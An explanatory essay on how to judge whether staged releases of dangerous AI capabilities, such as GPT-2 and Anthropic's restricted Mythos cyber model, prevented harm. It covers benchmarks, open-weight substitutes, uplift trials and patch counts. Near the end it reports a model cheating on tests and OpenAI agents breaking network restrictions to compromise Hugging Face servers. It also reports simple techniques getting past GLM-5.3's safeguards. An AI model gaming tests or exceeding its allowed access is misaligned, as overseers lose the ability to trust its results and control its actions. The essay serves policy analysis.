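# How to Show That a Staged Release of a Dangerous AI Capability Prevented Harm

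## What is a staged release, and what would it mean for one to prevent harm?

In a staged release, a developer gives an artificial intelligence (AI) model, or one of its capabilities, to a limited group first and then widens access in steps. Developers do this when they think some users would do damage with the model and they want time to study the danger or let others prepare for it. The AI company OpenAI used the term in 2019 for its release of the language model GPT-2. In April 2026, another AI company, Anthropic, restricted access to a far more capable model that could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Whether such restrictions prevent harm depends on what would have happened without them, and GPT-2 is a good example of why this is hard to establish.

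OpenAI trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in text from the internet. The largest version had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and it wrote well enough that OpenAI's staff worried about fake news, impersonation in email and automated abuse on social media. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI responded by releasing the model in stages. The company published a version with 124 million parameters in February 2019, one with 355 million in May, one with 774 million in August and the full model in November, nine months after the first.

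Meanwhile, OpenAI monitored websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation and organising hate movements for signs of misuse. It found people discussing how to misuse GPT-2, but they showed a limited grasp of the technology, and there was no sign that anyone was writing the code to do it. The discussion had declined by mid-May. Solaiman and colleagues could say much less about states and other well-funded groups, which are hard to observe. When OpenAI released the full model, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far" and conceded that it could not be aware of all threats.

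Nobody could say whether the delay was the reason. It may have kept the model from people who would have abused it. GPT-2 may also have been of little use to spammers at any date, since Solaiman and colleagues thought it was still difficult to make a language model produce convincing template messages without a good deal of human supervision. Or skilled groups may have misused it without anyone noticing. OpenAI cited the lack of misuse as one reason for publishing the larger versions, which treats it as a sign of modest danger rather than of a successful delay.

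The capability also stayed out of reach for less than nine months. In *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, a dissertation that draws on 42 interviews with members of the AI research community, Shevlane estimates that a malicious actor would have had to wait about four to seven months to download a comparable model. Two graduate students at Brown University posted a copy of the 1.5-billion-parameter model in August 2019, and a team at the software company Salesforce published a slightly larger model in September.

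OpenAI's secrecy affected those dates in both directions. The Brown students had wanted to study GPT-2 and built their own after failing to get access. An undergraduate in Germany told Shevlane that the mystery around the model made copying it more attractive, but he decided against publishing his weaker copy because a researcher persuaded him that the field needed a norm of caution. Companies such as Hugging Face and AI21 held back their own large models to match OpenAI's schedule. Shevlane calls the staged release "a partial success", referring to how well it slowed the spread of such models, not how much harm it averted. Vanya Cohen, one of the two Brown students, said in MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) that withholding the model did more to slow research on countermeasures than to slow replication. If Cohen was right,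 the delay may have done more harm than good, but no one measured either effect.

### Forms of staged release

OpenAI published weaker versions of GPT-2 first. It also gave four partner research organisations early access to study the larger versions, either under a legal agreement or through a secure interface. At each stage, it publicly released the model's weights, the file of learned parameters that anyone with suitable hardware can run and modify. A developer cannot recall weights once people have downloaded them, so a cautious developer usually releases them last or not at all.

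The alternative to handing over weights is hosted access, in which the model stays on the developer's computers and users send it requests over the internet. The developer can then refuse requests, watch for abuse and close accounts. This control lasts only as long as the weights stay secret. In 2022, Stability AI offered hosted access to its image generator Stable Diffusion before a planned release of the weights, and the weights leaked 12 days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

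Some developers vet their users. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that by June 2026 OpenAI was checking security researchers and organisations before giving them models that could speed up their defensive work. Other developers release a model to everyone but restrict access to its dangerous capability. Anthropic says that Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, both from June 2026, are the same underlying model. The public gets Fable 5, in which separate AI systems called classifiers detect requests about cybersecurity and some other topics and pass them to a weaker model. Selected defenders get Mythos 5, which does not have the cybersecurity safeguards.

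People may not be able to use a model on the day it is released. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a model's availability from people's access to it. Anyone may download the weights of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, for example, but running the model locally takes at least $200,000 worth of processors. An easy interface, however, lets people with little skill use a model, including malicious people. A measure of delay should therefore run to the day an attacker could first have used the model.

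### Harm compared with what?

The harm that a release decision prevented is a difference between two quantities:

prevented harm = H(alternative) − H(decision taken)

Here H(decision taken) is the harm that followed the actual decision over some period, and H(alternative) is the harm that would have followed a different, named decision over the same period. The counterfactual is what would have happened under that different decision. Investigators can try to count the harm that occurred, though they will miss some of it. They can never observe the counterfactual, so they have to estimate it.

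The answer can depend entirely on which alternative the release is compared with. Suppose a developer gives a model only to 50 software companies, and 40 serious incidents follow within a year. The numbers below are invented.

| Alternative decision | Incidents under the alternative | Incidents under the staged release | Incidents prevented |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Immediate public release without safeguards | 100 | 40 | 60 |
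| Immediate public release with safeguards | 35 | 40 | −5 |
| No release to anyone | 55 | 40 | 15 |

In the first row, attackers get the full capability at once. In the row with safeguards, the developer blocks most attackers but still lets thousands of smaller firms check their own code, so the result is slightly better than under the staged release. With no release at all, attackers obtain a rival company's model later in the year, when no defender has prepared. In this imaginary year, the staged release either prevented 60 incidents or caused five, depending on which row it is compared with. Some of the disagreement over GPT-2 arose because people compared its release with different alternatives. OpenAI compared its schedule with publishing all four versions in February, whereas Cohen compared it with letting researchers use the full model to work on defences.

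The number of incidents prevented also depends on the period counted. If a restriction delays an attack from March to November, it prevents one incident in a count that stops in June but none in a count for the whole year. Anyone who claims prevention also has to say which harms are in the total, because in a simple count, the theft of a customer list has the same weight as the shutdown of a hospital.

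### Attacker delay and defender head start

A restriction can reduce harm in two ways. It can delay attackers by keeping the capability from people who would misuse it, and it can give defenders a head start, so that they can use the capability to remove weaknesses before attackers can look for them with equal skill. Anthropic's case for restricting its model rests on both, but in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) the company said it expected many other AI companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, and warned that they might release them without safeguards. If so, the delay would be short, and most of the lasting benefit would have to come from what defenders do in the meantime. On the day of the announcement, the programmer Simon Willison made a similar judgement in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*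 (2026), calling extra time for trusted teams a reasonable trade-off.

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets someone do what the owner never meant to allow, such as reading private files or taking over a machine. An exploit is a working method of using that flaw. A patch is a correction to the code that removes the flaw, but it protects users only once they install it. A CVE (short for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) is a publicly disclosed vulnerability with a standard identifier. By convention, researchers disclose a flaw 90 days after discovering it, or around 45 days after a patch if the patch comes sooner, so public records lag behind the discovery and patching of flaws. Developers also fix some flaws without announcing them.

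A vulnerability has been exploited in the wild when somebody has used it in a real attack on systems whose owners did not consent. A laboratory demonstration does not count. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's developers do not know about or have not yet patched, whether or not anyone has used it in an attack. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) uses the term for flaws previously unknown to the developers. It announced "thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities" but did not show that anyone had used them in attacks. A zero-day counts as exploited in the wild only if attackers were already using it when it became public.

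Delaying attackers averts a loss only if several conditions all hold. There must be someone who wants to cause harm and who would have obtained the capability under the alternative decision. They must lack a substitute, meaning another model, tool or skilled person that gives them roughly the same capability. The restricted model must have been enough to turn their plan into a working attack, and that attack must have been one that would have got past the victim's other protections and done damage. Finally, the attacker must not cause the same damage later or by another method. With GPT-2, two of these conditions look doubtful. The people on the forums apparently lacked the skill to build anything with the model, and from August 2019 they could have downloaded the Brown students' copy.

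The chain for a defender head start has different conditions, which one of Anthropic's examples illustrates. Anthropic's May progress report on *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a flaw that the company's restricted model found in wolfSSL, a cryptography library used by billions of devices. The model built an exploit that would let an attacker forge the certificates browsers use to recognise genuine websites, so that a fake bank page would look legitimate. The developers have patched the flaw (CVE-2026-5194).

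That establishes the early links: a defender with access found a real flaw, and a patch exists. The discovery prevented harm only if defenders would not have found the flaw in time with tools already on the market, and some attacker would otherwise have found and used it. The makers of all those devices must also pass the patch on, and their users must install it, before an attacker learns of the flaw. And the attacker who would have used the flaw must not do the same damage through a different one. A count of patches does not show whether any of these later conditions holds.

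If six conditions in such a chain each hold 80 per cent of the time, independently of one another, all six hold together only about 26 per cent of the time (0.8⁶). The real probabilities are unknown and surely not independent, but the calculation is a reason to distrust any figure for attacks prevented that is simply the number of flaws found.

The two routes, delaying attackers and giving defenders time, need separate evidence. Defenders could release ten thousand patches even if criminals already had an equivalent tool. A careful test might show that no public model came close to the restricted one, which would support the claim that attackers were delayed but wouldn't show whether any defender had used the time. The routes can also conflict, because each new organisation with access can fix more software but is also another place from which the capability could escape.

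### The main case: Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced its restricted model, Claude Mythos Preview, on 7 April 2026, along with Project Glasswing, a programme for the organisations that would receive it. The partners named at launch included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and said that it did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available. The head start began before the announcement. Many partners had already been using the model for several weeks, and Willison traced what appears to be the fix for one of the advertised flaws, a 27-year-old bug in the OpenBSD operating system, to 25 March.

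On 2 June Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, with power, water, healthcare and communications much better represented than before. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

A week later, on 9 June, it released Fable 5 to the public and offered Mythos 5 to the Glasswing partners. According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026), the US government sent Anthropic a letter on 12 June ordering it to cut off all foreign nationals, and a US official said the letter came from the Commerce Department. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for every customer. This interruption might look like a ready-made test of the restriction's effect. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government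 directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that its other models stayed available. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June, and that Fable 5 came back worldwide on 1 July.

The split between a public and a restricted model continued into the autumn. At the start of September Anthropic made Fable 5.1 generally available and kept Mythos 5.1 for vetted partners in areas such as cybersecurity and life sciences, as reported in Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Then, on 6 October, Anthropic replaced the single level of its vetting scheme for security professionals with three tiers, described in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026):

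- Defense Access covers work such as incident response, malware analysis and confirming that reported vulnerabilities are real. Organisations and individuals can apply, and organisations face no default limit on users.
- Red Team Access adds authorised attacks on an organisation's own systems and the development of exploits. It is open to organisations only, with up to 75 users each.
- Specialized Access is for testing critical systems such as power grids and interbank transfers. Anthropic reviews each applicant together with the US government and allows up to 25 users. Existing Glasswing members move to this tier.

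All three tiers include Mythos models. In six months, access to a Mythos model with reduced safeguards expanded from roughly 50 invited organisations to any independent researcher who could pass an identity check and describe a legitimate use. These researchers still face more blocks than Glasswing members do.

Given this history, it is awkward to treat "the restriction" as one decision with one effect. On 2 June Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built safeguards strong enough for a general release of such a model, but on 9 June it declared its safeguards robust enough and released Fable 5. By the company's account, a public release with adequate safeguards was not an option in April, and the realistic alternatives then were an unprotected release or continued secrecy. From 9 June, the comparison is between the protected release and keeping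 the whole model inside Glasswing for longer.

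## What could attackers have done without the restricted model?

A restriction can delay only those attackers who lack a good substitute. The quantity to measure is therefore the difference the restricted model makes:

marginal capability = success rate with the restricted model − success rate with the best substitute

The baseline is the success rate attackers could reach with the best substitute for the restricted model. It has to be measured on the same tasks as the restricted model's rate, with the same budget, the same tools and people of the same skill. If the restricted model completes 60 per cent of the tasks and the best substitute completes 55 per cent, the restriction lowers attackers' success rate by 5 percentage points, not 60.

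The baseline, meaning what attackers can do without the restricted model, rises as better models become public. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, the runner-up in one government test was the company's own public model, Claude Opus 4.6. By July the public could also use OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) from the Chinese company Z.ai. The restricted model's marginal capability can therefore fall to zero even if the model doesn't change and stays restricted.

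### How the set-up changes the gap

Testers inflate the gap between the restricted model and its substitute if they give the restricted model more computing effort or better tools. They can also hide the gap by using tasks that are too easy. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran into this problem in spring 2026. To compare models over time, it limits some attempts at its shorter hacking exercises to 2.5 million tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest exercises on every attempt despite that limit, and GPT-5.5 solved five of the six every time. Scores this close to the maximum can't show how far apart the two models are. AISI also found that recent models gain disproportionately from higher token limits,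 so a low limit can narrow the measured gap between a new model and an older substitute.

"Equal budget" can mean equal tokens or equal money. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that a long simulated attack using 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, compared with $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, both Chinese open-weight models. At those prices, one Opus attempt costs as much as about 70 DeepSeek attempts. Retries can compensate for a low success rate. A model that succeeds one time in ten has about a 65 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Cheap retries are worth less on a real network than in a laboratory, because a failed attempt may set off an alarm.

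What attackers could have done without the restricted model also depends on their skill. Schneier on Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) points to an analysis of a smaller, cheaper model that did just as well but needed more scaffolding, meaning extra instructions and software the user builds around the model. Someone who can build good scaffolding has more substitutes to choose from than a novice, so the restriction may do little to hinder an expert even if it greatly hinders a beginner.

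### What the tests of Mythos Preview found

One of AISI's two tests of Mythos Preview used capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a target system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded 73 per cent of the time on expert-level exercises, averaged over five runs of up to 50 million tokens. No model could complete exercises at that level before April 2025.

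The other test was a simulated company network called The Last Ones. An attack on it takes 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all the steps. It did so in 3 of 10 attempts, each limited to 100 million tokens. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. The network had no active defenders, and actions that would trigger security alerts carried no penalty, so AISI could not say whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems.

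These figures came from an early version of the model. A newer version completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, and a second simulated attack that no earlier model had completed in 3 of 10. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a research group's review of the public evidence, reports that Glasswing participants received the newer version. Some people who thought Mythos Preview was no better than GPT-5.5 had been looking at results for the early version.

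The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another government testing body, ran a benchmark called ExploitBench, which covers 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Testers give the model a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that corrects it, so the model does not have to find the flaw. The model has up to 300 messages to build the most powerful exploit it can. Its score is the share of 16 milestones it reaches, averaged over all the flaws. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) reports the results, along with scores on CTF-Archive, a collection of capture-the-flag challenges from a university's training platform.

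In *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, Mosk (2026) cites a larger academic benchmark of 898 real vulnerabilities in V8, the Linux kernel and ordinary programs. The benchmark counts only complete exploits, which let the attacker run any code on the target. Epoch AI notes that the standard protections were turned off, and that the benchmark's creators think only 60 to 70 per cent of the vulnerabilities allow such an exploit.

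| Test | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.8 | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ExploitBench, % of milestones reached | 57.2 | 40.7 | 38.1 | 21.4 |
| 898 real vulnerabilities, working exploits | 157 | 120 | – | – |
| The Last Ones, completed attempts out of 10 | 6 (newer version) | 3 | – | – |
| CTF-Archive, % of challenges solved | 65.6 | 70.5 | 48.4 | 39.3 |

The strongest evidence is from ExploitBench, where Mythos Preview led GPT-5.5 by 16.5 points. Each score has a margin of error of about one point, so chance does not explain the lead. The Last Ones is much weaker evidence. If two equally good models completed nine of 20 attempts between them, chance would produce a split of six and three, or a more uneven one, about 37 per cent of the time. GPT-5.5 scored higher on CTF-Archive, though by a margin that chance could explain. Mythos Preview's lead was in building exploits and did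 not extend to every kind of hacking task.

Even for exploits, the marginal capability depends on which models an attacker could use. CAISI tested the American models with their outer layer of safeguards switched off to see the most they could do, but the public gets them with those safeguards on. An attacker who could get round OpenAI's safeguards had a baseline of 40.7. For an attacker who could not, the best substitute in the table is GLM-5.2, which refused none of ten exploit-building tasks CAISI gave it, and the difference grows to 35.8 points. Before Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June, that attacker had only weaker substitutes.

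### Finding a flaw and exploiting it

The security start-up AISLE challenged the idea that Mythos Preview could do something new, claiming that even some small open models could recognise several of the vulnerabilities Anthropic had showcased. But AISLE had given those models the relevant pieces of code, and recognising a flaw in a passage that someone has singled out is easier than finding that passage in a large program.

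Epoch AI distinguishes finding flaws from exploiting them, since a model can be much better than its rivals at one without being better at the other. It combined about 15 cyber benchmarks, most of which measure exploit-building, into a single index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90 per cent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (interval of one to five).

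Epoch AI knew of no public benchmark for finding flaws in source code that was hard enough to separate the best models, so it had to rely on reports from people who had used Mythos Preview. Those reports were mixed. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, considered it as good as elite security researchers. The maintainers of curl, a widely used library for transferring data, got one low-severity vulnerability and four false alarms from it. They had reportedly run several other AI scanners beforehand, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos Preview found more than those tools had. Because curl is among the most thoroughly searched software, this result is weak evidence about neglected code, where Mythos Preview may have had more left to find.

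Glasswing participants found many flaws, but Epoch AI thinks older models might have found many of the same ones if participants had used Anthropic's usage credits to run them. It thinks Mythos Preview is better at finding flaws mainly because it raises fewer false alarms and better judges which flaws are serious. Being good at exploitation helps with this, because a model that can build an exploit can check whether a suspected flaw is real.

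If AISLE is right about discovery, its argument weakens the case for a defender head start more than the case for attacker delay. Attackers need a working exploit as well as a flaw, and public models were clearly behind at building exploits. Defenders mostly need to find and confirm flaws, and they could perhaps have done much of that with public models if somebody had paid for it.

### How long the lead lasted

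On 30 April, 23 days after Anthropic's announcement, AISI published its evaluation of GPT-5.5. Schneier on Security called the model "comparable to Claude Mythos" and noted that it was generally available. The Mythos results that AISI had published by then came from the weaker version, and the later scores in the table show that GPT-5.5 was still behind at building exploits. Still, much of Mythos Preview's lead over public models was gone within about three weeks, at least for anyone who could get past OpenAI's safeguards.

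Open-weight models are a more worrying kind of substitute, because users can remove the safeguards and run the models where no company can monitor their use. In July AISI estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed models by four to seven months, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June, matched models from February on 70 short exercises, but on a simulated network called The Last Ones it got only as far as a model from November 2025. AISI treated the second comparison as weaker evidence because it rested on few simulated networks. It also warned that its estimate did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April.

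The first sign came that same month with Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model completed The Last Ones in 1 of 10 attempts and reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the most capable American models. On ExploitBench it scored 32 per cent, well above GLM-5.2. But it did not reach the final milestone, running any code the attacker likes, on any of the 41 flaws, while the most capable models did so on 20 of them on average. Because ExploitBench gives credit for partial progress, its scores understate how far Kimi K3 trails the leaders for an attacker who needs a finished exploit.

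Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and carried out a small staged release. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that selected security partners got access first and that Z.ai held back the weights for two weeks. GLM-5.3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym, a benchmark of known flaws, but trailed both on ExploitBench. Epoch AI had already judged CyberGym scores too close to the maximum to distinguish strong models, so the ExploitBench result is more informative.

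Sources disagree about whether GLM-5.3 matched Mythos Preview. On 29 September, Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that models with similar capabilities "have now arrived". In simulated tests, they used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, uses Epoch AI's index to place GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. Counting back from August, that means January or February, before Mythos Preview was publicly known. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and had warned that such models were coming, so Barry's lower estimate of GLM-5.3's capabilities deserves at least as much weight.

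Lacking the restricted model mattered less by November, when Moonshot AI released the weights of its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which had come out in October. According to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), it did about as well as Mythos 5, Anthropic's June model, on three new simulated networks with stronger defences. Since Epoch AI rates Mythos 5 as modestly better than Mythos Preview, attackers who depended on open weights probably waited five to seven months after April for an equivalent of Preview. On 2 June, Anthropic had expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. By its own account, the first open-weight one took less than four months. How much a wait this long lowers an attacker's chance of success depends on how much longer the same attack takes with a substitute.

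Withholding the model may also have affected these dates. If Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to everyone in April, rival developers could have studied it and trained on its output, and the open-weight equivalent might have arrived sooner.

### Flaws that no model has seen

Most of these comparisons rely on flaws that are already public. The model may have been trained on the advisory, the exploit or the fix, or it may look them up during the test. Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026) argue in *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* that a high score on such a benchmark may show prior exposure rather than an ability to exploit new flaws. A substitute usually comes out later than the restricted model, so its training data is more likely to include published solutions, which will make the lag between the two models look shorter than it is.

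Models can also reach the right answer in ways the testers didn't intend. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 violated its instructions in tests by the security firm Irregular. Heldt and colleagues recount a more serious case from July 2026, when OpenAI agents looking for benchmark solutions used previously unknown vulnerabilities to bypass network restrictions and compromised servers at the AI company Hugging Face. A score obtained that way doesn't measure performance on the assigned task, though the break-in itself was an impressive attack.

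To avoid these problems, Heldt and colleagues built tests from five software environments with no public solutions. The tests included unpatched vulnerabilities that the researchers had reported privately. Each system had three hours to produce an exploit or, in a separate task, a repair. Fixed grading programs, rather than another language model, scored the results from 0 to 1.

GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 5, one of the best closed models, at exploiting flaws with no published solution. Their average exploit scores were 0.593 and 0.600. Two other Chinese models, Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K3, averaged 0.533 and 0.519, and GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 0.133. The study did not include any Mythos model, and each average rests on only nine or ten comparisons, in programs that the researchers chose because they knew them well. Some of the differences may also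 come from the tools, since Opus 5 ran in Anthropic's Claude Code, GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex and the Chinese models in OpenCode.

GPT-5.5 produced a successful attack for 201 of 209 disclosed vulnerabilities. That rate is far above any exploit score on the unpublished flaws, but the tasks and scoring also differed, so we can't attribute the whole gap to prior exposure.

Heldt and colleagues found no general advantage for attackers or defenders. Repair scores were higher than attack scores in two of the five environments and lower in the other three. Their follow-up attacks suggest that counting repairs is an unreliable way to measure a head start, because in 92 of 524 test intervals where a defender had stopped the original exploit, another exploit still worked. The intervals are not independent of one another, and some included unfinished repairs, so this is not a failure rate for released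 patches.

### Uplift trials in biology

Software attacks are common enough that investigators can at least compare test results with what happens afterwards. Deliberate biological attacks are so rare that a year without one is almost no evidence that a restriction worked. Evidence on biological risk therefore comes largely from uplift trials, in which researchers test whether people given a model do better than people without one. Heldt and colleagues instead measured what AI systems do by themselves.

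*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the most realistic trial so far. Between June and August 2025, the researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to work either with language models or with the internet alone. They did physical laboratory tasks that together resemble part of the work of producing a virus. In the group with language models, 5.2 per cent (about four people) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent (about five people) in the internet group.

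There were so few successes that if language models had doubled the completion rate, the trial would have failed to detect it roughly 70 per cent of the time. Models may have helped modestly on individual tasks. The group with models had the higher success rate in four of five tasks. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 69 per cent of that group succeeded, compared with 55 per cent of the other group. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks, they estimated that models raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, but the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so models could also have lowered it.

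Language models appear to help novices much more on computer-based tests than in the laboratory. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), Zhang, Knight and colleagues compared novices who had models with novices who had only the internet, on eight sets of biology problems relevant to biosecurity. Those with models were about four times as accurate. But being able to answer difficult questions evidently doesn't mean a novice can get an experiment to work, so a developer that relied on the written test alone would have overestimated how much its model helps a beginner in the laboratory.

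Neither study measures how much help a restriction on a new model withholds from attackers, because the control groups had the internet but no language model, and an attacker in 2026 can download one. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models it tested, though it did not check whether the answers were accurate. A trial for a staged release would have to give its control group the best public model. Comparing that group with a third that had only the internet would show how much the public model already helps.

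## How many flaws found during the head start were fixed before attackers found them?

Defenders probably had five to seven months to remove flaws before an open-weight equivalent of Mythos Preview appeared, but finding a flaw protects users only if several more steps follow. Someone has to check that the flaw is real and report it to the people who maintain the software, who then have to write and release a fix. Companies that build the code into their own products have to ship the new version, and users have to install it.

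Anthropic publishes figures for part of this process, covering flaws that Claude models found when Anthropic itself scanned open-source software, which is code that anyone may read and reuse and that volunteers often maintain. The figures exclude flaws that Glasswing partners found in their own code, including more than ten thousand of high or critical severity in the first month. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, points out that outsiders can measure only the open-source part. A low count there does not mean that the partners achieved little.

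### From a finding to an installed fix

On 2 November, Anthropic (2026) listed 37,966 candidate findings on its disclosure dashboard. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a candidate as any distinct crash or suspected vulnerability that Claude found, before anyone checked it. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 candidates and confirmed 6,009 as real. Anthropic had reported 5,087 findings to the maintainers of 680 projects. It sent 1,862 of these after an outside review and 3,225 without one, sometimes because the maintainers had asked for unchecked findings. Maintainers had responded to 3,635 reports and patched 629 flaws in their projects' own code.

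Anthropic does not report how many patches reached products built on that code, and it cautions that a released patch may not be widely installed.

Two earlier snapshots show how the numbers grew. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, passed on the first figures to a security mailing list in May. In September, Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, analysed both the dashboard and the ledger, Anthropic's public list of individual findings. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reports 2,736 ledger entries out of 26,153 candidates.

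| | 22 May | Early September | 2 November |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Candidate findings | 23,019 | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 2,298 | 5,087 |
| Patched, according to the dashboard | 97 | 421 | 629 |
| Marked as fixed in the ledger | 27 | 202 | 217 |

The September figure for reports is the sum of 202 ledger entries marked as fixed and 2,096 marked as reported but not fixed. Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3, which Anthropic's researchers considered comparable to Mythos Preview, around the end of August. Maintainers then had roughly 1,900 reports from Anthropic for which Anthropic knew of no patch. Some of those reports were mistaken, and Anthropic may have missed some patches, but most of the reported flaws were probably still unfixed when attackers could first download such a model.

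In May Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches. Most reports were still within the customary 90 days, some maintainers patch without announcing it, and many were overloaded, with some asking Anthropic to send reports more slowly. By September the 90 days had passed for everything reported by 22 May. Even if all 421 patches belonged to those 1,596 reports, maintainers had fixed only 26 per cent of them. Anthropic also wrote that a serious flaw took two weeks on average to patch, but that average can include only flaws that somebody has patched.

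Anthropic calls human review "the rate limiting step". *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reported in October that people had reviewed about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities. But review may not be the only limit. Reports to maintainers more than doubled between September and November, while patches stayed at their summer rate of about 100 a month. Patches for the newest reports may simply come later. Or maintainers may be unable to work any faster, in which case more reviewers at Anthropic would mainly add to the maintainers' backlog.

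Cornelißen's own, much smaller project reported 120 findings in 15 open-source projects, each with evidence that the maintainer could reproduce. Maintainers have fixed 80 per cent of those findings, compared with 12 per cent of those Anthropic reported. Many of Anthropic's reports are recent, so the true gap is probably smaller.

### The dispute over the count

VulnCheck judges the ledger much more harshly than Anthropic does. In September Garrity calculated that maintainers had fixed only 0.8 per cent of the findings. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 217 fixes in November, just 15 more than in September, and called the result "a staggering failure". Maintainers had received another 4,866 findings with no recorded fix. VulnCheck has an interest in the subject because it sells vulnerability data, and Anthropic has an interest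 in a high count, but both used Anthropic's figures.

Garrity noticed in September that the dashboard listed 421 patches and the ledger 202, and suspected that Anthropic had let AI compile the ledger without enough checking. Cornelißen's simpler explanation is that the dashboard includes every fix Anthropic knows of, whether or not the maintainer answered the report, while the ledger's figure covers only entries with the status "fixed". The ledger probably also lags, because an entry seems to get that status only after the confidentiality period ends. Anthropic doesn't name the affected project until then, and Garrity could sort all 202 fixed findings by project. By the dashboard's count, maintainers fixed 208 flaws between September and November, so patching had not stalled.

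VulnCheck also divides the number of fixes by the number of all candidates, most of which nobody has checked. A candidate that turns out to be a harmless crash needs no fix. Dividing by the number of reported flaws would be better, although that number includes unchecked reports too. The news article *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) wrongly describes the 4,866 reported findings as almost 13 per cent of the 5,276 valid ledger entries. They are 92 per cent of those entries and 13 per cent of all candidates.

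The two sides also interpret duplicates differently. The ledger had two in September and 1,654 in November, and VulnCheck took the increase as a sign that other people were finding the flaws while Anthropic held them back. Anthropic, though, defines a duplicate as a finding that matches another of its own. It marks an entry as withdrawn if others already knew about the flaw, but also if it retracted the entry or replaced it after editing. The 419 withdrawn entries therefore include an unknown number of outside discoveries. The duplicates still took up maintainers' time. In November Anthropic lowered its total of reports because many of those it had sent described the same bugs.

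### Real flaws and serious flaws

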